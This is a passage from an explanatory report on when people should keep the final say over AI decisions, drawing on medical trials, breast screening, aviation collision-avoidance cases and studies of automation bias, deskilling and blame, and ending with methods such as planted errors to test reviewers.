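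Their main comparison was between the pair and whichever of the two did better alone:

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the better party, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for tasks of deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the AI was the better party | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
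| The same, where people were the better party | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Pair against people alone, all tasks | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |

On average, then, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Which result matters depends on the deployer's options. A hospital that can't let software diagnose patients by itself should compare assisted doctors with unassisted ones, and can expect the assisted doctors to do better. If the hospital could remove the doctor, it should instead compare assisted doctors with whichever does better alone, the doctor or the software.

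Pairs lost most when the AI was more accurate than the person. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the same AI accuracy led to opposite results. The AI alone was 73 per cent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 per cent accurate, and the pair reached 69 per cent, so for every 100 reviews people's overrides introduced four more errors than they corrected. The AI also identified 73 per cent of bird pictures correctly, but people alone got 81 per cent right and the pair got 90 per cent. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures, which makes *d* at least 63 per cent.

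Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This is plausible but still a hypothesis. If it is right, it weakens the case for giving people final authority, because they would be worst at using their veto on the tasks where the machine outperforms them.

The result for creating content is less certain than the others because it comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, though its difference from the result for deciding was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing a text or making a picture combines an idea, which a person can supply, with a lot of routine work. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two. Only three experiments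 assigned each party its own part of the task in advance. The pairs in those experiments slightly outperformed the better of the two working alone, but three experiments are too few to rely on.

The results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, so the analysis can't compare that arrangement with others. Its coverage also ends a few months after GPT-4's release, and it provides little evidence about recent language models.

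### Doctors with language models

Later medical trials fill part of that gap. In 2024 Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases, with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives their median scores as 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, though *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cautions that this comparison was exploratory. It also describes a second trial, in which 92 doctors decided how to treat patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews these trials, the assisted doctors again had no clear advantage over the model alone.

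The doctors may not have known how to use a chatbot. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tool to Teammate* with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment with the doctor's and listed their disagreements. Seventy doctors worked through up to six cases each. They scored 75 per cent without AI, 82 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion after forming their own, and 85 per cent when they could use it from the start. Among the doctors who answered first, seeing the AI's opinion improved the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

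The better design closed most of the gap between the doctors and the AI, but the AI alone still scored highest. The paper gives the AI's score as 90 per cent in its summary and 87 per cent in its results. The difference between the AI and the assisted doctors was not statistically significant, and the AI's score came from only 30 answers.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test with a much newer model, GPT-5.4. They asked 101 US doctors to write plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. The doctors did better with AI than without it, but worse than leading models alone. They typically exchanged fewer than two messages with the model and left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added everything the model suggested to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model. The doctors evidently had useful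 ideas that the model lacked.

These scores probably favour the models, which can easily produce long and complete plans. Wu and colleagues marked plans against lists of possible actions that language models had helped to draw up, and counted a missing action as an error even if a doctor might have thought it too obvious to write down. The models were also far from safe. If a doctor had simply followed their advice, it could have caused severe harm in between 2.9 and 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37 per cent if the doctor had done nothing.

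*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* used chat logs from two trials to check whether doctors did worse when they told the chatbot less. Doctors who pasted in the whole case scored no higher than those who wrote summaries or typed short questions.

"AI alone" is also a slightly misleading name for what the researchers tested, because someone had already talked to the patient, examined her and chosen what to write down. The model benefited from that work, and the doctor had no chance to notice anything that wasn't on the page. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) makes a similar point, that these tests isolate one part of a doctor's job.

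*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinical officers treated patients with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0 per cent of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with the model, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether officers using the model did better than the model would have done by itself.

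The pattern in the meta-analysis mostly holds for doctors and language models. Doctors usually score higher with a model than without one, but in none of these trials did they reliably beat a strong model working alone. The evidence that doctors make the model's decisions worse is weaker than Vaccaro and colleagues' average suggests, since Everett and colleagues found no significant loss. Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases.

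### Breast screening

Breast screening provides stronger evidence because the trials are larger and involve real patients. In many countries two radiologists read each mammogram independently. The Swedish MASAI trial compared this routine with one in which software first estimated each woman's risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's advice available.

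In the first 80,033 women, the new routine found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 and the old one found 5.1. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In both groups, 1.5 per cent of women had a false alarm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0 cancers per 1,000, with 44 per cent less reading for the radiologists. Women screened with the new routine also had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, which are those found between screenings. That reduction may have been chance, but it offers some reassurance that the extra cancers were not just ones that would never have caused harm.

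No group of women in MASAI had their images read by software alone, so the trial can't fully compare people, AI and pairs, or show whether the last radiologist is necessary. It does show that a screening programme can reduce human review and find more cancers if it moves radiologists' attention to the images that need it most. Vaccaro and colleagues found this kind of division of labour in only three of their experiments.

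### The collision over Überlingen

Aviation has two of the clearest cases against giving a person the final say. The first concerns TCAS, a device that warns pilots of other aircraft. At high altitude, it issues a warning 48 seconds before two aircraft are due to be at their closest, and an instruction to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory, at 35 seconds. If both aircraft carry the device, their computers coordinate to give opposite instructions. The pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre.

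On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo jet with a crew of two were approaching each other at the same height over southern Germany. The only controller on duty in Zurich was moving between two screens about ten feet apart. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, he noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the automatic collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

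The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS advisory to descend. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, and was told that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. He didn't know about the advisories, and he was busy at the other screen when the Boeing's crew reported their descent. The copilot objected again five seconds before the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

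Both crews had followed their training. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool for avoiding other aircraft, while the Boeing's operator taught its pilots to put TCAS first. The German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) lists the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent as the immediate causes. It identifies contradictory rules as an underlying cause, along with the Swiss control service's practice, tolerated for years, of letting one controller work alone at night. The aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS.

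A similar mistake had nearly caused a disaster in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend towards another airliner. The crew followed the controller instead of TCAS, and avoided the other aircraft only because the pilots could see it. Human decisions both created the danger and ended it, but avoiding the collision left nine people seriously injured.

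An override is especially dangerous here because each instruction is safe only if both crews follow theirs. The Boeing's descent was safe as long as the Tupolev climbed. Once the Tupolev's crew overruled its device, the Boeing's crew was descending into danger even though it was correctly following its own. The accuracy formula leaves this out because it treats each decision as separate.

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, pointed out in a letter after the collision that its training objectives had called for pilots to follow an advisory over a controller's conflicting instruction since 1997. It strengthened its operating procedures in 2003. The current British version, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately, even if the controller says otherwise, and forbids them to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot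 reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

Under this rule, the controller no longer has the final say, but the machine's authority is not complete, because the pilot can still refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. A separate rule, UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, keeps the pilot in command responsible for avoiding a collision. So a person can remain accountable for a decision while having very little discretion over it. The exception has to stay narrow. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, warned that some crews might read their manuals as permission to ignore an advisory because of what they could see out of the window.

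### A jet that pulls itself up

The second case goes further, because the machine takes the controls. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost their bearings, are concentrating on a target or have passed out in a tight turn. Edwards Air Force Base counted 34 such crashes of US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Since 2014, many F-16s have carried Auto GCAS, software that automatically pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

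Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of these pilots, a trainee who lost consciousness in flight. He would have died if the software had waited for his approval. By Baum and Laux's test, a pilot with Auto GCAS is a switch rather than a gate, because the system acts without waiting for approval but, as Defence Blog notes, the pilot can override it. This suits the situation because doing nothing is fatal. A gate is safer only when waiting for the person does no harm.

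The accuracy formula also works when the pilot decides first and the machine reviews the decision. Pilots avoid the ground on almost every flight, so *a* is very close to 1 and even rare interference could do more harm than good. The designers took this into account. According to Air Combat Command, the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. It does not intervene until the last moment, when a conscious pilot would almost certainly have pulled up already.

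TCAS and Auto GCAS show that a machine can deserve priority over a person in an emergency. But each does one narrow job, and everyone agrees on what counts as failure, so they are much weaker evidence for giving priority to a language model that advises doctors on hundreds of different conditions.

### Choosing between approval, monitoring and control over policy

A deployer can have people approve each case (in the loop), monitor the system (on the loop) or control only its policy (in command). Kandikatla and Radeljić propose choosing by risk, with approval where immediate human judgement can prevent harm, as in a clinic, and monitoring for lower risks. This is a sensible starting point, but the level of risk can't settle the choice alone. With Auto GCAS, the pilot's life was at stake, but requiring approval would have been fatal.

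It makes sense to consider first whether a person would have time to make a considered decision. If not, requiring their approval would be either useless or harmful, and the deployer has to choose between monitoring and control over policy. If there is enough time, the next consideration is whether a mistake can be undone. A bank can unblock a customer's card within minutes, so it can let software block suspicious payments and correct the errors afterwards. But a mistake that leaves a family on the street for the winter can't be undone.

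The next consideration is measured skill, which means *a*, *d* and *o* for the actual staff and cases. The stakes determine how much weight to give each kind of error and how much evidence to demand before removing a person. If nobody has measured skill, approval is the better default for serious decisions that can wait. If people can't agree on what counts as a correct decision, measurement won't help, and the choice has to rest on the arguments about accountability and human judgement.

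Applied to some of the examples so far, this might give:

| Decision | Time available | Can a mistake be undone? | What is known about skill | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse emergency housing | Days | Rarely in time | No agreed correct answer | A caseworker approves each refusal |
| Read a mammogram | Days | Not if a cancer grows unnoticed | Radiologists with software find more cancers | One radiologist approves most results, two approve high-risk ones |
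| Block a bank card | Seconds | Yes | The bank can measure it | Staff monitor the system and unblock cards |
| Pull up a fighter jet | Seconds | No | The system can act when the pilot can't | The system acts, and a conscious pilot can override it |
| Reword an appointment letter | Hours | Usually | The hospital can check a sample | The hospital controls policy only |

A deployer can require human approval for some of a system's outputs and not others. The housing office could let the software put families forward for a flat automatically and require a caseworker's approval only for refusals. This would save time and keep a person involved in the decisions where a family has most to lose. But giving a flat to one family means another doesn't get it, so the office would also have to watch for families who never reach the top of the list.

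The arrangement can also change as evidence comes in. A hospital that adopts new software could start by requiring a doctor's approval for every case, and record what the software proposed, what the doctor decided and what was right. After a few hundred cases it would have rough estimates of *a* and *o*. Estimating *d* would take longer, since an AI that is right 98 per cent of the time makes only about ten errors in 500 cases. If doctors' overrides did more harm than good for one kind of case, the hospital could move that kind to monitoring and keep approval for the rest. After a major update to the model, it should require approval for every case again until it has new estimates.

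## Making a person's final say effective

A rule that a doctor must approve every case doesn't ensure that she can catch the software's mistakes. She may have no time to look properly, know too little about its weaknesses, or get into trouble for disagreeing with it. Many governments nevertheless treat the rule itself as a safeguard.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in the public sector. By human oversight he means a person's judgement on a single decision, such as when a judge considers a risk score in deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful"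 human involvement.

Green's first finding is that most of the evidence contradicts these policies' assumption that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode an algorithm's advice, but frequently to detain people it had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

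Green's second finding, quoted in the previous section, is that these policies legitimise faulty algorithms. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score which never changes a sentence is useless. If it does change sentences, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's doubts about its accuracy.

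People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively, so the first finding is too strong if it means they never can. Green himself mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis also found that people and AI together did better than either alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI. Whether oversight works therefore depends on the task and the staff, which is a good reason to test it in each case.

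Green proposes that agencies do this before they adopt an algorithm. In the first of two stages, the agency publishes a written justification. The agency must explain why using the algorithm is acceptable at all, since Green thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, are wrong however accurate the algorithm becomes. The agency then considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm helps them.

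The agency also has to show that its staff can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on members of the public, then running experiments with the staff who would use the algorithm, and continuing to monitor after adoption. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and can reject it. He bases this stage on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

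Under the proposal, people would debate a bad algorithm before it harmed anyone, and the agency's leaders would have to answer for the choice. But the proposal puts nearly all of the burden of proof on the algorithm. Caseworkers who decide alone also make mistakes and treat similar families differently, and Green's default doesn't require anyone to show that they decide well. The housing office should measure how well its caseworkers decide both with and without the ranking. An agency that runs its own experiment can also choose easy cases, so the council would need someone who can spot this.

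### The attack on clinicians in the loop

Two medical journals published similar criticisms in 2026. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a Lancet viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, who call human oversight of medical AI more symbolic than substantive. They argue that clinicians' working constraints prevent them from questioning the software properly. A single reviewer also tends to miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. In many poorer countries, doctors have so many patients that constant oversight is unrealistic and may add to the risk.

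Regulators want clinicians to review the output of AI systems before acting on it, which makes people who are already short of time the last check on somebody else's product. In *Clinician in the loop*, an analysis for the BMJ, Toro-Tobon (2026) objects that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* presents the argument of Davy van de Sande and two colleagues that a clinician's involvement protects patients only if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can actually intervene. The hospital has to create these conditions, starting when it buys the system.

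Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that the clinician needn't be the only safeguard. In their scheme, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a system designer watches for a gradual loss of accuracy over many cases, and a compliance officer can order retraining. The radiologist then doesn't have to notice a fault that shows up only across thousands of patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly propose that communities should be able to suspend harmful systems and that institutions should carry more of the liability.

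A rival answer is to remove the doctor. Medical Economics reports on an essay arguing that once AI is reliably better than doctors at a task, adding a doctor tends to make outcomes worse. The trials described in the previous section give this some support for written cases, but much less for a whole consultation.

The reply from Duke is convincing about hospitals that could provide the conditions but haven't done so. It offers little to a clinic with one doctor and 200 people waiting. That clinic should not count the doctor as a safeguard, and should use only systems that are safe enough without that safeguard.

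### How doctors respond to wrong advice

The main psychological obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. A person may act on a false warning, or overlook a real problem because no warning came.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

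| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made the suggestions themselves, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product misleads them.

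*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a newer trial that used real doctors and a real language model. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered advice from GPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. The preprint reports that the doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for their reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

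These scores cover all six cases, including three in which both groups saw sound advice, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large. But the doctors didn't simply copy the chatbot. Those given flawed advice still put the right diagnosis first in 76 per cent of all cases, so even if they got every unaltered case right, they must have got about half of the flawed ones right too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted the chatbot, so some may never have seen the errors.

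The Pakistani trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were with no advice, while correct advice helped them a great deal. Both effects come from the same habit of taking advice, so a hospital that just tells its staff to distrust the system may lose the benefits too.

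Researchers made errors common in these experiments to study them. Errors may be much rarer in ordinary use, and months of good advice could make people less watchful. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports such an effect from his own research. People relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and they missed even obvious errors when the answers became wrong.

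### What the reviewer needs

The conditions from Duke are a good start, but it is more useful to check whether the reviewer has information, time, competence, authority and motive. Knowing the system is different from being skilled at the task, and neither helps a reviewer who has no reason to use it.

The person needs information, which includes the evidence behind the case, the AI's conclusion and some idea of where the system usually fails. A caseworker who sees only that a family ranks 212th can't tell whether the software misread a blank income field. An explanation from the AI is a poor substitute for the case file. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Spatola mentions a finding that explanations help when checking them is easier than doing the task, and when users have an incentive to check. A box around a suspicious spot on a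 mammogram may meet that test, but a page of fluent argument for a rare diagnosis probably won't. A log full of approvals made without opening the file is one sign that people are deciding without the information they need.

Time is the easiest condition to check. Suppose a doctor has to approve 300 cases in an eight-hour day. Without breaks or interruptions, she has 96 seconds for each case. If a proper check takes four minutes, she can do only 120. She could spend eight minutes on each of the 30 hardest cases, but that would leave about 53 seconds for each of the other 270, and she would have to know in advance which cases were hard.

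In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every grade and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. A manager can suspect that reviewers are short of time if they approve hard cases as quickly as easy ones.

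Competence is hard to secure because, as Green points out, agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes. Junior staff are the least able to do this. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. When the model's answers were biased, much of the benefit disappeared. If people began to do worse on cases they handle without the AI, that would be a sign that they are losing competence.

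Authority means that the reviewer can refuse the AI's output without a penalty. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and thinks it is a harmless cyst, while the software flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the software turns out to be right. She is allowed to disagree, but agreeing is quicker and safer for her. Some agencies add to this pressure by requiring a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override. That may prevent careless overrides, but if approving the output takes one click, staff will learn that approving is less trouble. An override form that demands much more work than approval is therefore a sign that reviewers lack real authority.

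The fifth condition is motive, which is easily forgotten. Sterz and colleagues, whose work Faas and colleagues build on, say effective oversight requires "fitting intentions", meaning that the person wants to do the job properly. Watching a system that is nearly always right is monotonous, and a manager who rewards only speed gives staff a reason to stop checking. If reviewers find many more errors in the week of an announced audit than in other weeks, they have the skill and perhaps the time, which suggests that they lack motive in the other weeks.

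### Whether people lose the skill

Doctors who rely on AI every day might become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study of 19 endoscopists and 1,443 examinations they did without AI. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI for routine use and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

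This study was observational, so nobody randomly assigned examinations to the periods before and after the change. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. The fall is large enough to worry about, but it doesn't prove that AI caused a loss of skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

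| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. For both groups, the difference between the first and last phases could easily have been due to chance. This study didn't randomise the order of the phases either, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

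The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. In the earlier study, the odds of finding a growth fell by about 27 per cent. For the experienced Norwegians, the 95 per cent interval runs from 24 per cent lower odds to 12 per cent higher, which just excludes a fall that large but does not rule out a smaller one. The studies also counted different growths. The experienced Norwegians each did only about 180 examinations with AI, so the result cannot show what ten years of use would do. Hospitals have good reason to monitor how well their doctors perform without AI, but they do not yet have good reason to assume that AI has damaged that skill.

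### Blame and the moral crumple zone

When the conditions are missing and something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame because their name is on the decision, even though they had little control over the outcome. This protects the people who built or bought the system. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", as discussed in the previous section.

Green describes a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. Representatives of the three companies behind the system immediately blamed the officers. The police chief later said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers were partly at fault because they could have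 investigated more thoroughly, but they hadn't chosen the system, and the people who had chosen it blamed them.

A person can be blamed for an outcome without feeling responsible for it, and someone who doesn't feel responsible may take less care. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of available choices affects how responsible people feel. The 274 participants watched videos from an autonomous delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI had greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the last round, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

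People allowed only one action felt less responsible than each of the other groups. They also felt that they had known less and had contributed less to the crash. People with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, and ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't change either. The group with one action also made more accurate decisions than the rest, but cutting the number of actions from six to two did not detectably improve accuracy.

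So a designer can remove some bad options without making people feel like bystanders, as long as a real choice remains. Participants with one action could reject it, but that didn't save the drone. Across all groups, participants rejected everything in only 44 of 2,800 decisions. A radiologist who can only accept or dismiss the software's finding has more of a choice than the participants with one action if dismissing it leads to a further step, such as a second scan.

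The participants weren't trained overseers, and no real drone crashed. The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, which is a poor guide to how much blame they deserve. A company could add a pointless second option to make its staff feel responsible, and Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". They cite a common view in philosophy that people are responsible for harm only if they contributed to it and understood enough about the situation. A reviewer who has no usable alternative, or who can't know that the output is wrong, doesn't meet that standard.

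Hospitals can reduce the problem by deciding beforehand who is responsible for what. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* suggests that developers should be responsible for the system's stated limits and for testing updates, healthcare organisations for local evaluation, training and monitoring, and clinicians for interpreting the output for their own patient. This doesn't settle every case, but it at least keeps an inquiry from ending at the doctor's approval.

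### Remedies and what they cost

Each of the main remedies takes staff time or carries its own risk. The table compares them for the doctor with 300 cases a day. The figures of 30 seconds, four minutes and an hour a week are invented, but the differences are large enough to be useful.

| Remedy | Extra staff time per day | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor records her own judgement first, at 30 seconds a case | 2.5 hours | She may record a hasty guess |
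| The AI shows how uncertain it is | Almost none | She may relax when it is confident and wrong |
| A second doctor reads every case | 8 hours | Both may follow the same wrong output |
| A second doctor reads one case in ten | 48 minutes | Someone has to pick the right cases |
| Each case gets four minutes | 12 hours | The hospital needs two and a half doctors instead of one |
| The doctor practises without AI for an hour a week | 12 minutes | Patients lose the AI's help if she practises on real cases |

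Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's makes it harder to follow the machine without thinking, and Green cites evidence that it can improve decisions. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion scored slightly lower than those who used it from the start. That AI was very good, and the trial wasn't designed to test what happens when it fails. A first judgement also leaves a record of what the doctor thought, which helps anyone who later wants to check whether the review changes anything.

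Showing a model's uncertainty is easier than estimating it accurately. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which doctors see how accurate the model usually is and a colour indicating its confidence in each case. This should direct attention to the doubtful cases. But if the colours are badly calibrated, they will steer attention away from the confident mistakes, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. A hospital should therefore check how often the "confident" answers are right on its own cases before showing doctors the colours.

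A second reader helps less than one might expect. If two doctors each catch half of the AI's errors independently, and either can overturn the output, they catch 75 per cent between them. If both are misled by the same convincing outputs, they still catch only half. They also overturn more correct outputs between them, nearly 10 per cent if each independently overturns 5 per cent. Requiring both to agree before overturning an output reduces these wrong overrides, but two independent doctors then catch only a quarter of the errors. It is usually better to have the second doctor read the case without seeing the AI's output or the first doctor's opinion, and to use these second readings for the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

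Limiting the caseload is the most expensive remedy and the hardest to avoid, because most of the others take time and won't work if the doctor still has only 96 seconds for each case. Paying for careful review may use up all the labour savings the AI was bought for, so a manager should check whether any would remain before signing the contract.

Practising without AI keeps people able to judge the system and to work when it is down. The Norwegian results suggest a reason for inexperienced doctors to do this practice on recordings rather than on patients. These doctors found more polyps with AI than before they had it, so they might miss more polyps in patients examined on a "no AI" day.

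### Why the override rate proves little

Managers who want to know whether oversight works often look at how many outputs the reviewers override, because the software records it automatically. Some of the guidance that Green surveyed says that if people agree with an algorithm too often, the decisions should count as fully automated. But the number says nothing about whether the overrides were right. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 cases, 50 of which the AI gets wrong:

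| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| AI errors corrected | 45 | 5 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 5 | 45 |
| Errors left at the end | 10 | 90 |

A and B both have an override rate of 5 per cent, but A removes most of the errors and B nearly doubles them. A rate close to zero is just as ambiguous, since the reviewer may not be paying attention or the AI may be excellent. Setting a target override rate would make things worse because staff could meet it by overturning outputs at random.

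A change in the rate is more informative. If overrides halve in the month after management raises the caseload, somebody should find out why.

### Planting errors and counting corrections

A more direct test is to insert cases in which the AI's output is known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers correct. The Pakistani researchers did this in an experiment, and a hospital can do it during normal work by attaching wrong outputs to old cases with known outcomes and mixing them in with the day's cases. The software must hold these cases back after review so that a missed error never reaches a patient's record.

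If reviewers correct 20 of 40 planted errors, the estimated rate is 50 per cent. The usual approximation for the 95 per cent interval is

0.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.5 ± 0.155

The true rate is therefore probably between about 35 and 65 per cent. This estimate is precise enough to show that the reviewers miss a lot, but not to detect a small change. To halve the width of the range, the hospital would need four times as many planted errors, or 160.

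Forty planted errors aren't many for a busy reviewer. If one in every 100 of the doctor's 300 daily cases is a planted error, she sees three a day, which take her about five minutes, and the test is finished in 14 working days. A higher share would be faster, but people who meet an obvious mistake every few minutes start looking for them, so the test would overstate how many they normally catch. The planted errors should also resemble the ones the system really makes, because absurd ones would be too easy to spot.

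The hospital should also use old cases with known outcomes to count how many correct outputs the reviewers overturn. It can put both rates into the accuracy formula from the previous section to see whether the review does more good than harm. A housing office has no such outcomes, but it can still plant obvious mistakes, such as an income with an extra zero, and check whether caseworkers notice them.

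Staff should know that the test exists, but not which cases belong to it. If managers use it to punish people, reviewers will start to override anything doubtful, and the results will reflect their fear of punishment. The test is also too small to judge individuals, because forty planted cases split among eight reviewers is only five each, and one person's score would be mostly luck. It is better suited to evaluating the overall arrangement, and the hospital should repeat it after staff have used the system for some months, when they may have stopped looking closely.

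The hospital can also use planted errors to compare remedies. Suppose it cuts the caseload and the reviewers then catch 30 of 40 new planted errors. The improvement is 25 points, with an interval of roughly 5 to 45, so the change probably helped, but the size of the effect is still uncertain. If they still catch only half whatever the hospital tries, it shouldn't describe the doctor's signature as a safety check. In that case, Green advises improving the algorithm, and no longer using it if that fails.

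## What laws and military rules require of the human decision

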